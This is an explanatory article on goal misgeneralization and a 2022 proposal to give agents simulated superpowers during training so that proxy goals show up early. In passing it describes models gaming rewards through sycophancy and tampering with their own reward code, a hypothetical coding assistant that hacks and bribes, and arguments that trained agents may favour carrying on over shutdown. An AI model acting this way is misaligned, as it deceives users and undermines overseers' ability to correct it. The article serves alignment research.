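# Training AI systems with extra simulated capabilities to expose proxy goals before deployment

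## Goals, proxies and why training can fail to tell them apart

Training with simulated extra capabilities is a proposed AI safety technique for finding and correcting wrong goals in an AI system before anyone relies on it. Developers would let the system act in a simulation with powers it will not have in use, such as teleporting or moving objects at will. A system that has learned the wrong goal should then visibly pursue that goal while its mistakes are harmless, and further training could correct it. A 2022 forum post, *Inner Alignment via Superpowers*, set out the idea. The problem of wrong goals already appears in very small systems, including agents that play simple video games.

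Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and takes an action. The situation then changes, and a formula written by the designers computes a numerical reward. An episode is one full sequence of these steps, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In most current systems, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network to make actions followed by high reward more likely.

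Designers choose a reward to match their true goal, which is what they want the system to pursue. Training then keeps whatever policy scores well, without the designers ever writing a goal into the agent. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in ordinary training. An agent that has learned the proxy therefore scores about as well as one that has learned the true goal. The designers see no difference until the agent meets a distinguishing situation, where pursuing the proxy as well as possible can lead to worse results on the true goal. "Distinguishing situation" adapts the term "distinguishing levels" from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of game-playing agents.

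### The coin experiment

People have discussed this worry informally since at least 2016. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments that isolated it. The experiments used CoinRun, a platform game with software-generated levels. The agent starts at the left edge and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, beside a wall. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 such levels and became good at the game. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still moved through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

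The reward was correct on every training level because the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But running to the right earned the same 10 points as seeking the coin, so the agent's rewards did not favour either goal. Which goal an agent learns then depends on which is easier for its network and training algorithm to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy when the proxy relies on simpler features than the true goal, or when the agent achieves it more often along the way.

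Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. It is distinct from a failure of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent causes.

To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a policy traces in the new environment. One explanation has a goal-seeking agent behind the path, pursuing some reward function $R$ from a list of candidates:

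$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

Here $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior weight on each candidate. The rival explanation is that the path was produced by a "device", a rule from observations to actions with no goal, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is the corresponding average over devices. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the true reward is low in the new environment but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. The team checked this on a small grid, using scripted walkers in place of trained policies. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a walker that always headed for the old goal square and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it stumbled onto its old route. The sums become intractable in large environments, so the team judged goal-directedness in the games by behaviour.

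When the coin was in a random place on just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. A maze version required more variation. The team trained agents to find cheese placed somewhere within a region in the upper right corner, and the agents kept using the location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

It is also hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. The CoinRun agents had two parts, a policy that picks actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Yet when the team made the wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. In the same training run, the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the policy had learned only to move right. Someone who inspected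 the critic and designed a test around walls would have tested for the wrong proxy.

### A correct reward is not enough

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same failure in an agent that nobody had designed to show it. In a 3D world, the agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It earns a reward for visiting the correct next sphere, and a wrong one brings a penalty. During training, a partner bot that visits the spheres in the right order is often present, and the agent learns to follow it. When Shah and colleagues swapped in a partner that always goes to a wrong sphere, the agent still followed it, despite repeated penalties, and did far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to change course.

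They count an example as goal misgeneralization only if it meets three conditions. The system must do well in training and then badly in the new setting, with no further training in between. It must visibly keep its skills. And it must perform some non-trivial task almost perfectly, so that an observer can name that task as its goal. Following the bad partner qualifies. When the team instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of skill. Their formal definition is a little stricter than Langosco and colleagues' because it also requires the system to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally define "capable" as meaning that the system could be tuned to do the task quickly, compared with learning it from scratch.

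Shah and colleagues also reran CoinRun. Their agents earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they collected coins only by bumping into them. The researchers built many of their examples to fail, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence about how often these failures happen outside the laboratory.

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned maths word problems into four-option questions and trained models on a version in which the correct answer was always option A. Every answer was rewarded correctly. When tested with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B trained on this version chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%, not much better than guessing. The same model scored 82% after training on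 shuffled questions.

Some of these models kept much of the skill. On 66% of test questions, Qwen2.5-3B wrote reasoning that supported the right answer and then picked a wrong option, according to a second language model acting as judge. A cruder check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave 19%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not take the shortcut under the same reward.

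A model can keep following a proxy after the training conditions that produced it have changed. Mishra and colleagues gave the biased models 200 further training steps on shuffled questions. Some recovered, but others still favoured A, especially on subjects outside maths. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a similar result in 108 maze agents, most of them trained first to fetch one coloured shape and then, in a second stage, to fetch another. After the second stage, the agents still partly favoured features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. Their preferences were also consistent, although nothing in training required this. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. These agents were trained in toy mazes, but if the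 pattern holds in larger systems, it is an argument for introducing early in training the situations that distinguish a goal from its proxy.

### Wrong goal or wrong reward

Reward misspecification is a different fault that produces similar behavior. The reward itself is wrong, so maximizing it departs from what the designers want. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives sycophancy as a minor case, in which a model rewarded for pleasing users can raise its score by telling them what they want to hear.

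Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by checking the reward the system receives when it misbehaves. The CoinRun agent gets zero reward when it runs past a coin, so the reward is already correct and training on more levels with displaced coins will help. The sycophantic model gets a high reward for flattery, so training on more conversations that invite it will make the model worse, and its designers have to change the reward. An added capability, meaning an action, permission, tool or piece of information that the system has only in simulation, can expose either fault, so whoever runs the simulation needs to check the reward before deciding that more training will fix the problem.

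It is sometimes unclear whether a model learned the wrong goal from a sound reward or the reward itself was flawed. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that it had seen few harmful questions during this training and had learned to be informative regardless. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred the harmful answer, which would mean the reward was flawed. Both faults can also occur together. The DeepMind paper describes models that practised manipulating their reward in small ways, such as through sycophancy, and occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change the reward function.

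### Changed surroundings and grown abilities

In most of these experiments, researchers changed the environment after training by moving the coin, replacing the partner or shuffling the answers. A system can also encounter new situations because its own abilities have grown, even if the environment stays the same.

Shah and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that chops trees on a small grid and never stops learning. It gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops. New trees appear more slowly as fewer remain. With their settings, the chance of a new tree in a given step is about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent chopped so clumsily that the grid stayed nearly full, and every improvement in its chopping raised its reward. That experience fitted "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" equally well. Once the agent was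 good enough to clear the grid, it did so in most copies of the environment. It then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the team set the regrowth rate on an empty grid to zero, the trees never came back.

More capable systems could go through such changes during ordinary work. The forum post *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that an AI doing novel science has to learn new facts and skills, so its capabilities will change as it works.

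Collecting more ordinary examples is a reasonable response to changed surroundings, and it worked for the coin. Designers still have to know what to vary, though, and Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety as a core difficulty. Growth in ability is harder to address this way because an agent's experience includes only what its current abilities let it reach, so the data contain no reward, good or bad, for actions it cannot yet take.

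In another of their grid games, agents trained on 25-step episodes learned to hoard shields against monsters, and in longer episodes they kept hoarding after they had destroyed the monsters. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. Those agents could already destroy monsters, so the designers only had to lengthen the episodes, but longer episodes can't show what an agent would do with an ability it lacks.

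Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical coding assistant whose proxy goal is to have people click "merge" on its work. While its abilities are limited, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, so another thousand examples of useful code would not distinguish the proxy from the true goal. If it later becomes able to hack other computers and bribe people without anyone noticing, the two goals can lead to different behavior. The story is speculative, and they call its details implausible, but the obstacle it illustrates does not depend on those details.

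Waiting to test a system until it has the ability also has drawbacks. Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that developers cannot now observe how a system would behave if it were much more intelligent. Once it is more capable, fewer tests are safe to run, unless its overseers get correspondingly better at limiting its options. For instance, a system with strong hacking skills may be dangerous to run at all behind ordinary computer security.

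*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that if an observer knows nothing about the nature of a coming change, an agent's past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision the agent might make after it. The agent can be more predictable if the observer knows something about the change, such as how common high blood pressure will be among a medical system's new patients. The theorems concern changes in the environment, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to growth in ability, which gives developers a reason to work out which abilities they expect and study those. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that results on the limits of such prediction treat the agent's goal as given and fixed, whereas a trained agent may have picked up a goal that matched the designers' objective only in training.

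## The proposal to give agents extra capabilities during training

Designers can ask whether a system would be safe with any ability at all, rather than predict which abilities it will gain. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) asks them to imagine that their system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If it would then do something terrible, only its ignorance and weakness were keeping people safe, and the designers should have written a different program. Yudkowsky wants them to treat any such behaviour as a bug, even if they never expect the system to have that much power.

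One of his reasons is that designers cannot be very confident about how much an advanced system will be able to do, or how quickly, so its safety should not depend on their estimates. He also thinks a failure under extreme conditions exposes a more general flaw. Suppose NASA found that its software would crash and blow up a rocket's engines when four planets lined up. The engineers would call that a major bug even if the next such alignment were a century away, because correct software never blows up the rocket.

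A system passes the test if it notices that something strange has happened and shuts down safely, or if it waits for a person to approve the new ability, even if it could not use unlimited power well. A design in which programmers watch for sudden gains in power and press a pause button fails, because it works only if the gains come slowly enough for people to react. Yudkowsky prefers a system that detects the gain and pauses by itself. He similarly prefers a list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones, because when new options appear, a system with a list of forbidden plans may choose something harmful that nobody thought to forbid.

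Yudkowsky still sees a use for estimates of what a system can do. Designers might build an agent that does not seek unapproved contact with the outside world, and also put its hardware in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, as a backup in case the design fails.

In the discussion under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, one reader questioned whether a design must stay safe when one part of it becomes omniscient and the rest does not. The reader did not expect such large gaps between parts to open unnoticed, and thought designers could say fairly precisely how large a gap was safe. The reply was that a good design would detect an excessive gap and either limit the stronger part or shut down. The two sides disagreed about how likely such gaps are and whether a low likelihood excuses a design that cannot handle them.

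The omnipotence test is a standard for judging designs but includes no method for training an agent to meet it. Applying it also requires designers to predict what their system would do with unlimited power. That is difficult with a trained neural network, because its behaviour in training may be consistent with several goals. Developers can't simulate omnipotence, but they can give a simulated agent a few extra powers and watch what it does.

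### The 2022 proposal

*Inner Alignment via Superpowers* proposes using such powers in training. It appeared on 30 August 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post their work. Its authors wrote it in the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, under the researcher John Wentworth. The program, now called MATS, offers new researchers mentorship, talks and workshops, according to LessWrong's *MATS Program*. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, answered comments for the group. He has since written that most of his work from before mid-2023 does not represent his current views on how difficult alignment is, though he does not single out this proposal.

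The idea came out of work on *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a post from the same program. The post assumes that human-level AI will arrive soon and resemble EfficientZero, a game-playing agent that plans with a world model (a learned simulator that predicts the results of its actions). The plan was to find human values in the world model and use them to direct the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions. But the group realized that the policy could still go wrong even if designers could perfectly specify which worlds were good and which were bad. The policy would need examples of both, and of the actions that lead to them, and someone or something would have to produce those examples.

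For a coin game, designers can produce the examples by hand, because they know that the coin's position and colour might matter and can vary both. The group doubted that anyone could do this for human values, where designers might not think of the variations that matter most, so it wanted the agent to generate the examples itself.

Training would go mostly as usual, with occasional expanded episodes in which the agent has extra actions. In these episodes, the training process would also encourage the agent to explore states where it is uncertain whether it will get a reward. The reward would stay the same. The agent would earn it for achieving the true goal and get nothing for achieving only a proxy, and training would adjust the policy accordingly.

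For example, an agent trained only with yellow coins might be given the ability to alter its surroundings. The group would want it to try making yellow lines, which earn nothing, and then red coins, which earn the reward. After enough of these trials, it could learn that coins earn the reward whatever their colour. The agent needs encouragement to explore because it could otherwise make another yellow coin, collect the reward and learn nothing new. The group did not specify how the agent would estimate its uncertainty or how strong the encouragement should be.

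The method also depends on a reward that remains accurate in very strange situations. This is easy in a coin game, because a short formula can check whether the agent touched a coin, however odd the rest of the board looks. A reward meant to capture human values would have to be accurate for whatever world the agent built with its powers. The proposal assumes such a reward is available and offers a way to teach the policy which outcomes earn it.

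This plan is in some tension with the omnipotence test. An agent that stops and asks for approval when it receives a new power does well by Yudkowsky's standard. But in the coin game it would earn no reward for stopping, so training would teach it to use new powers as soon as they appear. Designers who wanted the cautious behaviour would have to reward it explicitly.

### Two ways a wrong goal can form

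The group hoped to prevent two causes of goal misgeneralization. One involves instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Their example is a child who likes lollipops, learns that money buys them, and grows into an adult who enjoys making money and never buys a lollipop. An agent could similarly come to value an action for its own sake if training reinforced that action in many different environments. In CoinRun, for example, running right was useful on every training level. The group proposed letting the agent skip the intermediate steps. If it can get to the coin without running, and training rewards it for doing so, then running is no longer part of every success.

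The other cause is ambiguity between goals that are usually achieved together. A pupil who wants to be good at maths may work for good grades, then discover that a hidden calculator raises their grades further without making them any better at maths. The remedy in this case is to let the agent pursue the proxy as hard as it can without rewarding it for doing so. In a coin game, for instance, an agent could fill the board with whatever feature it had come to associate with coins and find that this earns no reward.

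Both remedies break a correlation that ordinary training leaves in place. The agent either succeeds without taking the usual steps, or sees the usual signs of success but gets no reward.

The group expected the method to help most with changes caused by the agent's growing abilities, because the expanded episodes imitate those abilities throughout training. They expected a more indirect benefit when the environment changes. An agent that can try to build its own perfect world gets feedback on what a perfect world contains, and that knowledge may still apply when its surroundings look different.

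The proposal was intended as a partial solution. A very capable policy could still contain a different goal that becomes active only in certain contexts, so the hope was to keep the policy aligned for longer, not forever. The method is also meant to improve how well an agent's goals carry over to new situations, but it would not do the same for the agent's skills.

### The planned experiment

The group proposed to try this in a gridworld, a simple simulated board of squares, with an agent whose goal is to collect a coin. They listed four candidate powers:

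- moving the coin
- teleporting anywhere in the grid
- rewriting the contents of any cell
- walking through walls

The plan was to train two kinds of agent. One would use PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps based on the rewards its actions earn. The other would be model-based, with the rules of the grid written into its model by hand, so it could work out the results of an action before taking it.

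The greatest power the group envisioned for a model-based agent was the ability to "make all its dreams come true". The agent would rewrite its world model to represent the world it would most like to be in, and its reward would depend on how closely that world matched one in which it had achieved the true goal. In the comments, the group also sketched a milder "imagination mode", in which extra actions push the model's predictions in random directions. The group had no equivalent for PPO, which needs a separate simulated world in which to use its powers. They were unsure how to extend the PPO version to real applications without making training very different from deployment.

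The plan leaves out much of what an experiment needs, including a measure of success and a comparison group. A useful version would train some agents with the powers and some without, for the same number of steps, and then test both in ordinary episodes with the coin in unfamiliar places. It would also need to compare the powers with simpler remedies, such as moving the coin on a few training levels, which worked well in CoinRun and is much easier than building expanded episodes. The powers would be worth adding if they worked better than moving the coin, or worked as well without requiring designers to know in advance that the coin's position mattered. Gillen accepted that designers of a PPO agent could apply the same changes at random, but he expected the method to scale better if the agent found its own difficult cases.

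Nobody appears to have published results from this experiment. As of August 2026, the post had no updates or new data. Some commenters questioned how to build the training, and others questioned whether its lessons would last once the extra capabilities were removed, but none reported having tried it. Any evidence for or against the idea therefore has to come from experiments designed for other purposes.

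### Does success with a proxy mean the reward is wrong?

The proposal includes a rule for distinguishing reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization. If a proxy performs well under all of the agent's added capabilities, the problem counts as reward misspecification.

The rule works in some cases. For instance, a chatbot rewarded for pleasing users might flatter them much better if it could read their private messages, and its reward would keep rising.

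But a proxy can also keep earning reward because the added capabilities never separate it from the true goal. In a grid where the coin always lies in the top right corner, an agent may learn to go to that corner. If the designers let it teleport and walk through walls, it reaches the corner faster, but it still finds the coin there and collects the reward every time. The reward is correct, since the agent earns it only for touching the coin, which is what the designers want. The fault lies in what the agent has learned, but by the group's rule the designers would conclude that the reward is wrong.

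The power to move the coin could reveal this, but only if the agent uses that power. An agent that heads for the corner has no reason to move the coin, so the designers would have to rely on the encouragement to explore. Once the coin is elsewhere, going to the corner earns nothing, and the same agent appears to have the opposite fault.

A little notation makes the gap in the rule clearer. Let $J_R(\pi,c)$ be the return that a policy $\pi$ earns when it has added capability $c$, and let $J_T(\pi,c)$ measure how well the same behaviour serves the true goal. The group's rule looks only at the reward:

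$$J_R(\pi,c)\ \text{is high for every } c \text{ in the set } C \text{ that the designers tried.}$$

To show that the reward is wrong, the designers need at least one capability for which $J_R(\pi,c)$ is high and $J_T(\pi,c)$ is low. In the corner example, both values are high for teleporting and walking through walls, so the designers cannot tell from those episodes which goal the agent has or whether the reward is sound.

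The rule would be much stronger if $C$ contained every possible capability. A proxy that earned full reward in every world an agent could create would earn the same reward as the true goal, so the reward function would be wrong wherever the two differed. No real set of tests is that complete, so in practice it is safer to find an episode in which people can see the agent doing the wrong thing, and then check its reward. A high reward shows that the reward function is wrong in that situation, while a low one shows only that it is right there, since it may still be wrong elsewhere.

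The group's story about grades shows why the check is necessary: the pupil uses the hidden calculator whether the teacher rewards grades or actual skill at maths. If the teacher rewards skill, the calculator earns the pupil nothing, and the pupil was pursuing the wrong thing. If the teacher rewards grades, the calculator works, and the teacher is measuring the wrong thing.

### Testing, training and forecasting

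Developers can use an expanded episode to test a policy, correct it, or forecast how a more capable successor would behave. These uses rest on different assumptions, and an episode that suits one may suit another poorly.

In a test, developers leave the policy unchanged and look for harmful behaviour. One clear failure shows that something is wrong, but good behaviour is evidence only about the situations they tried. Simple reinforcement learning agents are difficult to test this way. An agent that has never had a teleport action has not learned when to use it, so its first choices may reveal little about its goal. It needs practice first, and that practice can change the goal the developers wanted to observe.

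To correct the agent's goal, developers use the reward from expanded episodes to update its policy. This succeeds if the agent then pursues the true goal in ordinary episodes, where it lacks the extra capabilities. Good behaviour in the expanded episodes is weak evidence of success, since the agent has just trained on them. Developers could reserve some capabilities for testing. For instance, they might train the coin agent with teleporting and cell rewriting, then test it with the ability to move the coin.

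One commenter on *Inner Alignment via Superpowers* suggested a similar approach for a physical robot, in which developers would deliberately weaken it and occasionally restore its full strength on a special obstacle course. Someone replied that a robot too weak to do damage can train at full strength, while a superhuman one could do enormous harm during training. The commenter had the more modest aim of finding dangerous behaviour in a robot before a company sells it. The idea makes more sense for that kind of testing than for training a superhuman system, because the robot's full strength is real and its mistakes could hurt people.

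Forecasting a stronger successor's behavior requires the most assumptions. Developers would have to believe that the successor will have roughly the same goal as the present system, and that the simulated powers resemble the abilities it will actually gain. Teleporting does not make a coin agent better at planning, whereas a more intelligent successor might find options that its designers never thought to simulate, and might also understand its situation better. An agent in the gridworld also cannot improve its own program, even if it can rewrite the whole board, because the program is not part of the board. Corrective training makes forecasting harder still, since the retrained agent may no longer have the goal that the developers observed.

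## When an added capability separates a proxy from the true goal

An added capability does not always expose an agent's proxy goal. The agent that learned to head for the top right corner could teleport there and still land on the coin every time. Before building expanded episodes, developers need to know which capabilities would make the agent lose reward by pursuing the proxy, and how often that would have to happen before training changed the agent.

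### Distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* offers definitions that help in choosing which capabilities to add. The paper calls each starting situation a level, $\theta$, and assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. $R$ is the true goal and $\tilde R$ is the proxy. $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ is the same quantity under $\tilde R$.

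A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese but has learned to go to the top left corner of its maze. If the cheese is in that corner, the same route is quickest for both goals, so the level is non-distinguishing.

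A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than $C$:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\not\subseteq \Big\{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C\Big\}$$

The words "at least one" matter because several policies may be equally good for the proxy, some harmful to the true goal and some not. A particular agent may happen to follow a harmless one, so the paper's full name for such a level is "possibly" distinguishing.

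Both definitions cover extra actions if the level determines whether the extra action has any effect. Each level is then a pair $\theta=(\ell,k)$, where $\ell$ is the layout and $k$ is 1 in an expanded episode, where the extra action works, and 0 in an ordinary episode, where it changes nothing. The action is on the agent's list in both cases. The same layout can be non-distinguishing with $k=0$ and distinguishing with $k=1$, in which case the added capability separates the proxy from the true goal.

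Along with these definitions, the paper assumes that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they have found them, and that the reward is correct at those levels.

### A loss too rare to matter

Training never finds a perfect policy, so the paper models it as finding any policy whose average return is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of training levels that are distinguishing. The paper's first theorem is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy pursues the proxy on every level and is still within the tolerance.

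The proof builds such a policy and adds up its losses. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, because what is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. On the others it can lose at most the whole return, which is 1. With $\pi^{*}$ as the best policy for the true goal,

$$V^{R}(\pi;\text{train})\ \ge\ V^{R}(\pi^{*};\text{train})-\alpha\cdot 1\ \ge\ V^{R}(\pi^{*};\text{train})-\varepsilon$$

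If a share $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, the same policy falls short by more than $\beta C$ on average in deployment. For example, with $\alpha=0.005$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$, it falls short by at most 0.005 in training and by more than 0.72 in deployment.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The paper's agents did fail in this way when levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal were rare. A second theorem rules out this failure when training keeps the loss small on every level.

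An expanded episode counts toward $\alpha$ only if the added capability separates the two goals. If one episode in ten is expanded, but the extra action separates the goals on only one layout in twenty, then $\alpha$ is 0.005. Developers could therefore run many expanded episodes and still stay below the tolerance.

### A five-cell corridor

A small invented example shows what else the loss depends on. An agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells, with a coin at the right end. The episode ends when the agent reaches either end, and its return is 1 if the coin is there and 0 otherwise, regardless of how long it took. In expanded episodes, the agent has one extra action, which moves the coin to the left end.

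An agent with the policy "go right" earns 1 in every ordinary episode. In an expanded episode it also earns 1 if it leaves the extra action alone. It earns 0 only if it uses the action and then walks right, away from the coin. If a share $p$ of episodes are expanded and the agent uses the action in a fraction $q$ of those, its average loss is

$$p\times q$$

Suppose $p=0.1$ and the tolerance is $\varepsilon=0.01$. An agent that uses the action 5% of the time loses 0.005, which is within the tolerance, so the proxy can survive training. An agent that uses it half the time loses 0.05, five times the tolerance, so training should change its policy. The loss equals the tolerance when the agent uses the action 10% of the time ($q=\varepsilon/p=0.1$).

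Every expanded episode here is distinguishing, so $\alpha$ is 0.1, ten times the tolerance. The theorem therefore does not apply, but the proxy still survives when $q$ is small, since $\alpha\le\varepsilon$ is sufficient but not necessary for a proxy to survive. The proof allows for an agent that loses everything on every distinguishing level, while this one loses only when it takes the action. Counting expanded episodes and ignoring $q$ would therefore overestimate the pressure on the proxy.

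The example also depends on ignoring time spent on the extra action. Under the paper's definitions, a delayed reward is worth less, so if the action takes a turn without helping the agent go right, the best "go right" policy never uses it. All the best policies for the proxy then collect the coin, so the expanded level becomes non-distinguishing.

### Learning to leave the power alone

Now suppose the agent does use the action half the time and training responds to the loss. The agent can recover its full return by learning to look for the coin and walk towards it, or by never using the action. In the second case, $q$ and the loss $pq$ both fall to 0, and the agent goes right as before. Both policies earn 1 in every episode, so the reward doesn't favor the first, and training can expose the proxy without correcting it.

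The second policy may well be easier to learn. It only requires the network to make one action less likely, whereas seeking the coin requires it to use information it has not needed so far.

A commenter on *Inner Alignment via Superpowers* raised this worry, suggesting that an agent might learn to use or avoid particular powers instead of learning to seek or avoid particular states of the world. The reply was that the agent would also train on ordinary episodes, so a policy of always or never using its powers would score badly. That seems right for always using them, because the agent would waste its turns in ordinary episodes. But an agent that never uses the action in the corridor loses nothing, so the reply holds only for powers that earn the agent more than it could get without them.

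Developers could choose such powers on purpose. Suppose the coin is ten steps away, each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, and the extra action brings the coin to the agent on the first step. An agent that ignores the action earns $0.9^{9}\approx 0.39$, while one that uses it earns 1. The first agent loses 0.61 in every expanded episode, or 0.061 on average with $p=0.1$, so ignoring the power now lowers its average reward. But the agent can recover this loss too and keep its proxy, by using the action whenever it works and going right whenever it doesn't.

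Developers can instead move the coin themselves before an expanded episode begins. "Go right" then loses the full 0.1, and the agent can't prevent the loss by avoiding an action. This is the usual remedy of varying the levels, which works only if the developers know what to vary. Rewarding exploration is an intermediate option. It raises $q$ while the exploration reward lasts, but it can displace the proxy only if the agent learns to seek the coin before that reward ends.

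At a minimum, developers should record how often an agent uses each added capability alongside its return. An agent that earns full return while almost never using a capability may be avoiding it, but an agent that seeks the coin would not need the capability either. Developers could distinguish the two by moving the coin by hand and watching which way the agent walks.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses a stricter condition, under which two goals diverge substantially if, in some situation, *every* policy that is best for the proxy is very bad for the true goal. The corridor does not meet this condition because one of the best "go right" policies doesn't use the added action and finds the coin. This is the better condition for developers to aim for when they choose capabilities.

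### Which powers expose which proxies

The 2022 proposal listed four powers for an agent that should collect a coin in a gridworld. Such a grid might have a maze of walls on the left and in the middle, with open floor in the last few columns on the right. The only way into the open area is over a yellow coin, the only yellow thing in the grid. An agent whose proxy goal is to reach the last column, stand on something yellow or get into the open area will collect the coin in every ordinary episode. The table shows whether each power would change that, assuming the agent already knows how to use the power and takes the quickest route to its proxy goal.

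| Added capability | "Go right" | "Go to yellow things" | "Reach open space" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the coin | Only if the agent happens to move it out of the way | No: the coin is still the only yellow thing | Only if the agent happens to move it out of the way |
| Teleport anywhere | Yes: it lands beyond the coin | No: it lands on the coin | Yes: it can land beside the coin |
| Walk through walls | Usually: it goes straight across and misses the entrance | No: it reaches the coin sooner | Usually: it misses the entrance |
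| Rewrite any cell | Usually: it clears a straight path past the coin | Yes: it makes a yellow cell nearby | Yes: it clears the walls around it |

Letting the agent move the coin does little to expose a proxy goal, although researchers exposed the CoinRun agents by moving it themselves. Rewriting cells is the only one of the four capabilities that exposes the yellow proxy. It also meets the stricter condition if time counts and the coin is more than two steps away, because painting the next cell yellow and stepping onto it is then quicker than walking to the coin, so every optimal policy for the proxy misses the reward.

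The entries depend on both the layout and the power. In this grid, teleporting exposes "go right" only because an agent can be in the last column without being on the coin.

It can also be hard to say what a proxy is. "Go to yellow things" comes from a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the line lay across its path to the gem, so colour seemed to matter more than shape.

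*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the training 100 times in a simplified maze, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it sees. Each agent then faced 1,000 test levels. When agents had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many went for the line and others for the gem. Screens make yellow by combining red and green light, and the proposed explanation is that some agents had learned to find the yellow line mainly through the green part of the image and others mainly through the red. If so, an agent that appeared to seek yellow things was really seeking anything with enough green in it, or enough red. If it could rewrite cells, such an agent might paint a cell green, and developers watching only for yellow cells could miss it. Because the agents differed only in their random seed,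 testing one gives only weak evidence of how another would behave.

### The goals that fit the training record

Listing proxies one at a time will always leave some out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all of them at once. They divide the states of the environment into those that the agent visited in training and those that it did not. The training-compatible goal set $G_T$ contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best one in every visited state:

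$$G_T=\{\,r:\ \text{the trained agent's action in } s \text{ is best under } r,\ \text{for all } s\in S_{\text{train}}\,\}$$

For CoinRun, $G_T$ includes functions that reward touching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the trained agent acts optimally in training, so $G_T$ always includes the true goal too.

Their main result concerns an agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Suppose shutting down is best under some goal in $G_T$. Swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for another new state, one the agent can return to repeatedly, produces a goal under which carrying on is best, because the agent can collect the larger reward many times. The new goal fits the training record just as well, since the agent visited neither state in training.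 If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least $n$ counterparts that favour carrying on. With nine of them, carrying on is best for at least 90% of the goals, leaving ties aside.

That fraction becomes a probability only if training picks a goal from $G_T$ at random. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifying assumptions, but it's doubtful because networks tend to learn some goals more easily than others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the proof assumes the agent has acquired some goal that fits its training, which nobody has shown for today's most capable systems.

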